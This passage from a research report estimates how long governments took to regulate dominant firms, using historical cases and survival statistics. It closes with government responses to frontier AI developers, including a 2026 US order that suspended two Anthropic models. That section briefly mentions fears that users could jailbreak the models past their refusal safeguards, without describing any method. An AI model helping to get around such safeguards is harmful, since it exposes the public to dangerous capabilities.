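The median total of nine years is a little low because it excludes the unfinished waits. Half of all 18 waits had ended by year 11, so 11 years is the fairer figure.

People rarely took long to notice a dominant firm. They may even have noticed Standard Oil before it became dominant, since the Mises Institute reports that in 1878 the House received petitions from Pennsylvania, with nearly 15,000 signatures, against railroad rebates.

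Most of the waiting came after the first law. The eleven finished cases with a dated law of their own took 191 years in total, and 133 of those years (70 percent) followed the law. But four slow cases account for most of that imbalance. In British rail freight, the federal railroads, Standard Oil and interstate telephones, 112 of the 148 years were spent waiting for a law to work. In the other seven cases, it was 21 of 43 years, or about half.

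### Moving the start and the end

Changing either end of the count changes the median far more than adding or removing a case does:

| Counted from | Counted to | Cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention or first service | Effective regulation | 13 | 37 years | 19 to 76 |
| Dominance | Effective regulation | 14 | 9 years | 3 to 53 |
| Dominance | First law | 13 | 3 years | −1 to 17 |

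The count from invention starts in 1830 for railways, 1838 for telegraphs (Nonnenmacher's date for Samuel Morse's patent), 1850 for Chicago gas, 1876 for telephones, about 1880 for electricity, 1903 for aircraft, 1920 for broadcasting, 1981 for the personal computer and 1998 for Google. It excludes Standard Oil because oil refining has no obvious starting year.

Somebody can therefore quote 37 years to make governments look slow or three years to make them look quick. Nine of the 13 first laws arrived within five years of dominance, but only three of the 18 firms or industries came under effective control in that time.

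*Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, is an earlier attempt to measure such lags, and it found that hardly anyone had compiled data on them. For driverless cars, it counts six years from a successful desert race in 2005, which it treats as the point of feasibility, to the first legislation, Nevada's 2011 law, although the early state laws left most questions of liability open. A commenter calculated lags for aviation from the Wright brothers' flight, and got 17 years for Britain, 18 for the Soviet Union and 23 for the United States. All of these figures run from feasibility to a first law, so they are not comparable with the nine-year median.

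Forecasters have the same trouble when they use base rates to predict inventions. To estimate when human-level AI might arrive, Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* requires the forecaster to choose four inputs, including when to start the count.

### From delays to a yearly rate

A forecaster usually wants to know the chance of regulation within some period, and a median delay does not give that directly. The hazard rate does, and the textbook chapter *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* shows that dividing endings by total waiting time is the best way to estimate it if it is constant. The 14 finished cases waited 228 years and the four unfinished ones waited 93, so

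h = 14 / (228 + 93) = 14 / 321 = 0.044, or 4.4 percent a year.

The chance that regulation has arrived within t years is 1 − exp(−ht). This gives about 20 percent over five years, or 1 − exp(−0.218), and about 35 percent over ten. The average wait, 1/h, is 23 years, well above the median because a few waits were very long.

Unfinished cases lower the rate because they add years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. IBM, for example, adds 17 years. Moving its start back to 1955 would reduce the rate only from 4.4 to 4.2 percent. Dropping all four unfinished cases would raise the rate to 6.1 percent and the five-year chance to 26 percent.

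The textbook method assumes that the reason a wait stops being observed is unrelated to when regulation would have come. IBM doesn't fit that assumption well, because new kinds of computer weakened both its position and the case for controlling it. Competition or a newer technology cut short three of the 18 waits (Western Union's, the first Bell monopoly's and IBM's), a rate of about 1 percent a year. Treating such endings as a separate risk lowers the ten-year chance of regulation only from 35 to 34 percent.

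A firm can be regulated and still keep its market. Bell's share of American telephones had grown to 83 percent by 1939, according to Broadband Breakfast, after both local and interstate regulation had begun.

Simple division becomes unreliable when there are very few endings. An old remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, point out that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for a decade. The chance of another quiet decade is 67 percent if a trial is a decade and 52 percent if a trial is a year. They propose a formula that avoids the problem, in which the chance of no event in the next t years is

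(1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

where S is the number of events seen in T years. For all 18 cases it gives a five-year chance of regulation of 21 percent, almost the same as before. For the three American computing cases alone, with one ending in 45 years, simple division gives 11 percent and this formula gives 19. A gap that wide means one ending is too little to go on. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their formula runs too high when there is good reason to expect a long wait, because it behaves as if one extra event had occurred.

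### How much 18 cases can support

Even if the cases were a fair sample, 14 endings would leave a wide margin of error. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is roughly 2.4 to 6.9 percent a year, which gives a five-year chance between 11 and 29 percent. This calculation uses the fact that twice the true rate multiplied by the total waiting time roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 28 degrees of freedom, twice the number of endings. The middle 95 percent of that distribution runs from 15.3 to 44.5, and dividing both figures by twice the total waiting time of 321 years gives the interval for the rate.

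That calculation wrongly treats the cases as independent. The railroad commission of 1887 became a model for later agencies, as the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* notes. *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States* (Wallsten 2007) describes how states first regulated railroads, then typically electricity and gas, and finally telephones. *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (Novak 2023) argues that railroad and utility regulation shaped how Americans later controlled monopolies of every kind.

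Related cases provide less information than independent ones. If the 14 endings provided only as much information as seven independent ones, the range for the five-year chance would widen to 8 to 33 percent. Seven is a guess, but the two telephone cases, the two Google cases and the two American railroad cases clearly overlap.

Other choices move the estimate itself:

| Cases used | Endings | Years waited | Yearly rate | Five-year chance |
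|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 14 | 321 | 4.4% | 20% |
| Earliest arguable end dates | 15 | 230 | 6.5% | 28% |
| Latest arguable end dates | 14 | 354 | 4.0% | 18% |
| Dominant before 1900 | 6 | 197 | 3.0% | 14% |
| Dominant 1900 to 1930 | 6 | 70 | 8.6% | 35% |
| Dominant after 1960 | 2 | 54 | 3.7% | 17% |
| All 18, plus five forgotten monopolies | 14 | 421 | 3.3% | 15% |

Several of the earliest end dates mark events that do not really meet the definition of effective regulation, such as the railroads' rate cuts of 1887, Britain's cheap trains of 1844, Microsoft's 1995 decree and the wartime takeover of the telephones in 1918. The earliest dates also include the American order against Google, counted as final. The latest dates include 1946 for the electricity holding companies and 2024 for Google in Europe.

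Local telephone regulation is harder to date than the main table suggests. Wallsten used AT&T's surveys of state regulators from 1911 and 1913, and found that three-quarters of southern states regulated telephone rates but fewer than a fifth of states elsewhere did. Many of the agencies that existed by 1913 therefore had no authority over rates. *Monopolization* reports that almost every state had a commission regulating telephone service by 1920, so the delay may have been 13 years instead of six.

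The American telegraph case is disputed in the other direction. Wolff argues in *The Telegraph Act of 1866* that Congress responded boldly to a new kind of monopoly, and that Western Union accepted a public interest in its business when it accepted the Act's terms. Counting the Act as effective regulation would cut the wait from at least 44 years to zero. It should not count without evidence that it changed Western Union's prices or its treatment of customers.

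Fifteen of the 18 cases are American, and the United States was unusual in keeping its networks privately owned. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), governments owned the telephone system in every other major country. Britain nationalised its telephones in 1911, while France, Germany and Switzerland had state monopolies from the start. A country that never had a dominant private telephone company has no delay to measure, so it cannot appear in the table. The three cases from outside the United States took 5, 9 and 53 years, too wide a spread to show whether other governments are faster.

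The selection of cases could bias the estimate in either direction. Historians write about long fights, which makes governments look slower than they were. But monopolies that eventually faded without any government acting against them are easy to forget, and leaving them out makes governments look faster. Adding five such monopolies, each lasting 20 years, would cut the five-year chance to 15 percent.

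The base rate depends even more on the choice of problem than on the choice of firms. Safety and licensing rules for American radio, aviation and nuclear power, British railways and New York's overhead wires took a combined total of about 29 years, counting from the start of each business. Five sets of rules in 29 years works out to a rate of 17 percent a year, or a 58 percent chance of rules within five years. This report includes those cases largely because they were quick, so their rate was bound to be high. It should not be averaged with the rate for market power.

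The rate may also change over time. It was more than twice as high for firms that became dominant between 1900 and 1930 as for other firms, which fits the spread of state commissions in those years. But with so few cases, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 16, and more often than that because the period was chosen after the results were known.

The rate also doesn't rise or fall steadily as a wait goes on. It was 3.4 percent a year in the first five years after dominance, 7.8 percent in the next five, 2.6 percent in the second decade and 4.3 percent after that. *Statistical Methods in Survival Analysis* recommends the Weibull distribution for rates that change steadily. Its hazard rate, κλ(λt)^(κ−1), grows with time if κ is above 1 and stays constant if κ equals 1. Fitting it to the 18 cases gives a κ of about 1.2 and a five-year chance of 15 percent, but only 14 of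 the waits ended, which is too few to tell 1.2 from 1.

The best estimate is that a newly dominant firm has about a 20 percent chance of being effectively regulated within five years and about a 35 percent chance within ten. A forecaster could defend anything from 10 to 35 percent for five years and from 20 to 55 percent for ten.

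## What caused the delays, and what ended them?

Weak regulators are the best-supported cause of the long delays. In all six of the slowest well-documented cases, the responsible agency lacked staff, money or legal power. The same was true in two of the seven fast cases. Hostile or slow courts are the next best-supported cause. Resistance from the firms explains less than one might expect, because firms also fought regulation in most of the fast cases.

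Delays often ended after a court ruling, a scandal or a change of president. But a court ruling could lead to a law within about three months or to none for nine years, depending on whether lawmakers already had a remedy and the votes to pass it.

### One firm against a million customers

The economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to defend a shared interest. Suppose a monopoly overcharges a million households by $2 a year each, and a $100,000 campaign for regulation would end the overcharging. The households would save $2 million a year in total, but a household that paid for the campaign alone would save only $2 a year. The monopoly would lose the full $2 million a year, so it has a strong reason to fight the campaign.

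*Collective action* (Olson, 2008) describes two ways around this problem. A group can be small enough for its members to bargain with one another, or it can offer benefits only to its members. Farm organisations, for example, deducted their dues from the rebates that cooperatives paid to farmers. Even then, organising "usually takes quite some time".

If this theory is right, governments should act soonest where the people harmed are few and easy to organise. Britain's newspapers are an example, since they led a successful campaign against the telegraph companies. But Pennsylvania's oil producers are a counterexample, since they organised in 1872 and the US government did not break up Standard Oil until 1911.

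In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler tested the idea on occupational licensing, which keeps out new competitors. Most licensed occupations served the general public, but vets served livestock farmers, who could organise against licensing. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. His other evidence was weaker. Larger and more urban occupations tended to get licensing earlier, but over half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

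Stigler also argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" for its own benefit. This fits Samuel Insull's campaign for state electricity commissions, but Standard Oil, the electricity holding companies and Google all fought the rules they eventually faced. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, raises the same objection in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022). He thinks the theory is better at explaining how agencies behave than how they begin, and that economists still lack a good account of when regulation starts. He suggests that companies often resist new rules because they have spent years learning to deal with the existing ones.

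*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) assumes that politicians want support from both customers and companies. Suppose customers would buy 4 million units from a monopoly at $6, 5 million at $5 or 6 million at $4, and each unit costs $2 to make. Cutting the price from $6 to $5 reduces profit by $1 million and benefits customers by about $4.5 million. A further cut to $4 reduces profit by another $3 million and benefits customers by about $5.5 million. A politician who gave a dollar of profit twice the weight of a dollar of customer benefit would make the first cut but not the second.

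Monopolies should therefore attract regulation, because a small price cut costs them little. Growing industries should too, because politicians have more gains to share out. The model fits electricity and local telephones, but Standard Oil and Google were also growing monopolies, and regulation took 32 years for Standard Oil and at least 17 for Google.

### Why a majority takes years to form

Voters who dislike a monopoly may still choose their representatives for other reasons. Stigler pointed out that politicians need a lasting coalition to win office, and that combining the voters who oppose favours to each industry is not enough.

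If this were the main cause, most of the delay would come before the first law, and agreement would come quickly once the issue matched existing political divisions. Railroad regulation followed this pattern in Congress between 1878 and 1887. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2001) adds that the conflict between North and South dominated politics for years after the Civil War. Regulation became a winning issue only later, when enough voters worked for large companies or depended on them.

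Coalition-building cannot explain delays after a law passed. Only one senator voted against the Sherman Act in 1890, yet Standard Oil was not broken up for another 21 years.

### Why regulators replaced courts

Before 1900, Americans usually took their disputes with companies to court. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that lawsuits stopped working once companies could afford to get around the courts by hiring better lawyers, delaying cases, using political influence over judges, or paying bribes. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received an average of eight months' pay, and about 40 percent received nothing.

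In their model, an inspector might succeed where a court fails because a smaller penalty is enough to make a firm comply. Suppose safety equipment costs a small firm $1,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. The firm will buy it only if an accident would cost at least $25,000 in damages, since the lower risk then saves it an average of $1,000. If an inspector catches half of all violators, a fine of $2,000 is enough.

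Now suppose any firm can escape either penalty by spending $100,000 on lawyers or bribes. Larger firms need more equipment, so the penalties must grow with them:

| Size of firm | Damages needed | Fine needed | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $25,000 | $2,000 | Courts or inspectors |
| 10 times larger | $250,000 | $20,000 | Inspectors only |
| 100 times larger | $2.5 million | $200,000 | Neither |

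Regulation's advantage is that it relies on small, likely penalties instead of large, unlikely ones. The largest firms can defeat regulators too, unless the government makes that harder. Glaeser and Shleifer see civil service reform as one way to do this, because it weakened the political machines that businesses used to influence officials.

The model deals mainly with accidents, but it fits some of the delays in controlling monopolies. The railroad commission became effective in 1906, when its orders became legally binding without court action. The European Commission could order Google to change its shopping results in 2017 and fight the appeals afterwards. American officials had to win in court first, and the resulting order on search took effect only in 2026.

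Legal doctrine also slowed regulation, independently of company spending. The Supreme Court based its 1895 sugar ruling on the line between state and federal power, and its May 1897 railroad ruling on its reading of a statute. *America as a Developing Country* (Cuellar, Levi and Weingast, 2020) describes three court defeats in 1935 for federal power over the economy. Those rulings gave the electricity holding companies some reason to think they could defeat the law Congress passed that year.

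Courts and divided powers do not fully explain the delays. British courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament, and Britain was faster with the telegraph, but it still took 53 years to control railway freight charges.

### Regulators without staff or power

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the railroad commission of 1887 as a response to a technology that had overwhelmed existing institutions. Judges and legislators lacked the speed and knowledge to set thousands of rates. But experts were also scarce. American economics became a university discipline only between 1880 and 1900, according to *Progressive Era Origins of the Regulatory State and the Economist as Expert* (Leonard).

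If delays come from agencies' limited capacity to enforce laws, then laws should exist for years with little effect. That happened with Britain's early railway laws, the Sherman Act and the 1910 law on interstate telephone rates. The agencies responsible for enforcing them had too few staff or other priorities.

Governments moved faster when they could give the job to an existing organisation. Wisconsin added telephones to the work of its railroad commission, and the British Post Office already ran a national network when it took over the telegraph.

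Modern agencies have far more experts, but procedure slows them down. Caputo reports that a recent revision of the American limit on fine-particle air pollution changed one number, yet took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Courts have also reduced agencies' independence. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, and in June 2026 it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo argues that these rulings are meant to make government more accountable but also make it less capable.

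### Did governments know what to do?

Some of the delay may have come from honest doubt. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that new technologies are still changing, and that many effects appear only when people use them on a large scale.

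Monopoly was easier to foresee than the dilemma suggests. Politicians warned of railway monopolies in Britain in 1836 and of a telegraph monopoly in the United States in 1842, but neither legislature took effective precautions. Organised complaints also tended to start early, so ignorance of the problem explains little of the later delay.

Collingridge was right that control becomes harder with time. In 1844, for example, Britain gave its government the power to buy railways at a later date, but by then mergers had made buying them impractical.

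The "pacing problem", a term associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant, is the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up. It does not appear to be the main cause of the delays, because the fastest-changing technologies would then have had the longest ones. Regulation took 53 years for railway freight, while radio got its own commission about seven years after broadcasting began.

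Technological change matters more once a case is under way. New kinds of computer weakened the case against IBM, and TikTok's growth helped Meta win in 2025.

Governments can also recognise a problem without knowing which rule would solve it. Nobody had broken up a national company like Standard Oil before 1911. But reformers often had a working example to copy. Belgium and Switzerland had state telegraphs before Britain did, and American states had railroad commissions before Congress created one.

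### Slow cases against fast ones

An important cause of delay should appear more often in slow cases than in fast ones. The slow cases, with delays of 17 to 53 years, are British railway freight, the American telegraph, the federal railroads, Standard Oil, interstate telephones and Google search in the United States. The fast cases, with delays of nine years or less, are the Illinois railroads, the British telegraph, local telephones, Chicago gas, Chicago electricity, the electricity holding companies and Google search in Europe.

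The other five cases are less useful for this test because competition ended the first Bell monopoly and weakened IBM, Microsoft's delay falls between the two groups, and the evidence on radio networks and airline groups is limited.

| Possible cause | Slow cases (of 6) | Fast cases (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms fought control | 5: all but interstate telephones | 5: all but local telephones and Chicago electricity |
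| The national or state legislature was deadlocked for years | 3: federal railroads, American telegraph, Google | None |
| Courts blocked or slowed control | 4: federal railroads, American telegraph, Standard Oil, Google | 2: Chicago gas, holding companies |
| The regulator lacked staff, money or power | 6 | 2: Chicago gas, holding companies |
| Nobody had tried a similar remedy | 3: British freight, Standard Oil, Google | 2: holding companies, Google |

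Regulator weakness shows the largest gap between slow and fast cases. If a regulator's strength had nothing to do with speed, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in 60. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone sorting the cases already knows how long each one took. Some entries are also debatable. The table lists American antitrust officials as weak because they cannot impose a remedy without winning in court, even though they have plenty of lawyers.

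Companies resisted regulation about equally in the two groups. Resistance may still lengthen delays, since a company can lobby for a weak law and then challenge it in court. But federal control of AT&T's interstate rates took at least 27 years even though the company welcomed regulation.

### The same shock, different results

Five kinds of event often came shortly before regulation, but each also occurred without producing it quickly:

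| Trigger | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or financial collapse | New York began removing electric wires two months after a lineman's death in 1889 | Congress took three years to pass a law after Insull's largest holding company collapsed in 1932 |
| Court ruling that left a gap | Congress passed a railroad law about three months after the Wabash ruling of 1886 | Congress took nine years to answer the railroad rulings of 1897 |
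| Exposé | Congress passed food and drug laws in 1906 under pressure from investigative journalists | The Sherman Act came nine years after Henry Demarest Lloyd's 1881 article on Standard Oil |
| New president | Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued Northern Securities within about six months | Grover Cleveland's second administration, which began in 1893, brought only two antitrust cases a year |
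| Firms that wanted regulation | Wisconsin and New York created strong commissions within months of a 1907 industry report | Interstate telephone rates had no active regulator for 24 years after the law of 1910 |

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major change needs a problem people take seriously, a remedy that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions that favour it. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but change still depends on having a remedy ready and enough political support to pass it.

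Both chambers had already passed railroad bills before the Wabash ruling, so Congress only had to agree on one text. After the 1897 railroad ruling, the remedy was just as clear, since Congress could grant the power to set rates, but it acted only after Roosevelt won the 1904 election on a platform that included restoring justice through regulation.

In 1971 Peltzman served on a White House committee that wanted more competition among railroads and trucking companies. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop the idea because truckers and their union had members in most of the 435 House districts. In 1975, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority. Inflation had made lower prices politically valuable, and Congress was paying billions to cover a bankrupt railroad's losses. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's 1971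 agenda.

The policy-window theory is hard to test because a window is easy to identify after a law has passed. But it predicts that laws will arrive in bursts, when a sympathetic government can pass several prepared remedies at once. *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History* treats the Progressive Era and the New Deal as separate periods of regulatory change. Of the 11 American cases with an effective date, eight cluster in those periods, in 1906–1913 or 1934–1938, a total of 13 calendar years. The eight decisions were not independent, since states copied one another's commissions, but the clustering is hard to explain if the timing of each industry's regulation depended only on when its own problem became serious.

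Elections therefore probably mattered more than accidents or exposés. Luck also played a part, since Roosevelt first became president after an assassin killed William McKinley.

### Is it sometimes wise to wait?

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that lawmakers are more likely to harm a new technology by acting rashly than by waiting. Companies build their business around a law, and some then have a reason to defend it even if it works badly. A large state's mistakes can also spread beyond its borders. California's flammability rule for furniture became a national standard in practice, and manufacturers across the country used flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic.

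If legislatures must act, Dickinson and Frazier want laws that expire unless renewed, take effect only when an agency can enforce them, and require a later review of their results. Until then, they would let courts deal with each harm as it arises.

History supports their concern about details. The American radio law of 1912 and early limits on railroad and gas prices stopped working as conditions changed. Those mistakes mostly left companies unregulated, but a working agency can do more lasting damage. Stigler noted in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. In the collection edited by Lancieri and colleagues, Susan Dudley credits the later move to competitive markets with benefits of tens of billions of dollars a year.

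Delay also has drawbacks, because a dominant firm can use the time to strengthen its position. The break-up of Standard Oil could not bring back the refiners it had absorbed in the 1870s. As a firm grows, it can also more easily afford to fight regulation. A $10 million legal campaign costs a company with $100 million in sales a tenth of its revenue, but a company with $10 billion only a thousandth. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, large firms can defeat private lawsuits more easily than they can defeat regulators, which suggests that relying on courts in the meantime is risky.

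The 18 cases are too few to show whether firms become steadily harder to regulate the longer they dominate. Individual markets provide stronger evidence of entrenchment, such as oil refining and web browsers, where competitors disappeared before the remedy took effect.

Waiting makes more sense when governments use the time to prepare. Britain had 21 years to prepare to use its 1844 railway powers but never obtained usable accounts from the companies. By contrast, the American Bureau of Corporations' report on Standard Oil helped Congress pass the Hepburn Act of 1906. Dickinson and Frazier also want governments to develop expertise before imposing duties, so the two sides disagree more about when to pass binding rules than about preparation.

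### Ranking the causes

| Rank | Cause | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulators without staff, money or power | High | Effective regulation almost requires a capable regulator, so the link is partly a matter of definition |
| 2 | Courts and divided powers | High for the United States before 1940, moderate otherwise | British railway freight had the longest delay without this obstacle |
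| 3 | Time needed to build a majority | Moderate | It explains waits for a law but not the years after one passed |
| 4 | Organised opposition from firms | Moderate | Firms fought in most of the fast cases too |
| 5 | Doubt about which rule would work | Low | Governments often ignored remedies that others had already tried |
| 6 | Rapid technological change | Low | It weakened the cases against IBM and Meta but explains few of the longest delays |

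The order of the first and fourth causes is the least certain part of the ranking. Railway directors in Parliament helped to weaken the 1844 Act, and if companies usually kept regulators weak in this way, their opposition should rank first. The best evidence against ranking it first is the regulation of interstate telephone service, which was ineffective even though AT&T had asked for it.

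## How quickly have governments responded to frontier AI developers?

Some governments placed binding limits on AI developers within months of 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend the service there after four months, and Chinese rules for similar chatbots took effect after eight and a half. The European Union took 32 months to impose limits, and California took 37. After four years, Congress has not passed a law aimed at frontier AI developers. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department made one of them, Anthropic, withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days.

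Several companies compete to build the best models and none clearly controls the market, so response times are measured from ChatGPT's release instead of from a date of dominance. This is the earliest reasonable starting point, so it makes governments look slower than a later one would.

### Italy and China

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used an existing law, the EU privacy law that had applied since 2018, to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on this data and no way to keep children from using the chatbot. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after explaining its use of data more fully, letting people object to that use and adding an age check.

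The ban lasted only four weeks, but OpenAI kept the changes it had made to get the ban lifted. The order can therefore reasonably be called effective privacy regulation, though it put no limits on what the model could do.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Companies had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any service that could influence opinion. They also became responsible for keeping banned political content out of their services' answers. Baidu opened its chatbot to the public at the end of August, after the government approved it.

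These rules were binding on Chinese developers and changed when they could release products, so the rules meet the definition of effective regulation. They had little effect on OpenAI, which did not offer ChatGPT in China. Chinese officials could move quickly partly because they had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and video.

### Europe's law for general-purpose models

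The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, so the European Parliament and national governments added a chapter on them during the negotiations. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal, compared with a little over three years for the Digital Markets Act.

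The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

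The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. These duties will now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many of these duties were due to start. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

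### Three American states

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. It required developers, under a Cold War law on defence production, to report the training of very large models and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order lasted less than 15 months, so it does not count as effective regulation.

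States filled some of the gap. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed:

| Law | In force | What the largest developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
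| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the state has already opened registration (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

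The shortest reporting deadline may in effect become the national one. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers an incident that both New York and California require it to report. It has until 4 March to report to New York and until 16 March to report to California, but once it has reported to New York, it has little reason to delay its report to California.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. Publicity and the threat of stricter laws may matter more than the fine.

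### The fight over preemption

Congress has argued mainly about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to challenge state laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and California's law remains in force.

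On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

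Obernolte turned part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would also set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

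According to Tech Policy Press, the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The AI Kill Switch Act is also before Congress. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

U.S. states have some historical reason to resist federal preemption that comes without strong federal rules. The Telegraph Act of 1866 weakened local control of Western Union, and no federal agency had power over the company's rates for the next 44 years.

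### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration became more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Officials drafted an order that would reportedly have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release. Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the White House withdrew the draft on 21 May after the president worried that it would hold American companies back in competing with China.

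Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The order directed officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

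In early commentary, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* read that clause as a sign of little appetite for regulation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agreed that the order ruled out mandatory approval, but pointed out that a government test of dangerous abilities is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

### Nineteen days without Fable

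Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for general use, with more safeguards. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company shut off both models for everyone.

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic obviously wanted its models back, but the letter gave no details of the security concern that would let outsiders judge.

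The Commerce Department's legal authority was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's letter was a type of confidential notice that tells one company it needs a licence for a particular export. The regulation the department cited deals with military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners.

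American law can treat a transfer inside the country as an export. If a San Francisco company gives controlled source code to a French engineer there on a temporary visa, the law counts that as an export to France. But someone using Fable only types a question and reads the answer, and never receives the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as receiving it.

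The department could answer that foreign developers might copy some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing, because programmers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet export law does not treat sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export. A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

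The government lifted the ban a week later. It had first let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July. In return for the end of the ban, it agreed to look for and address security risks and to let federal officials test future models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks.

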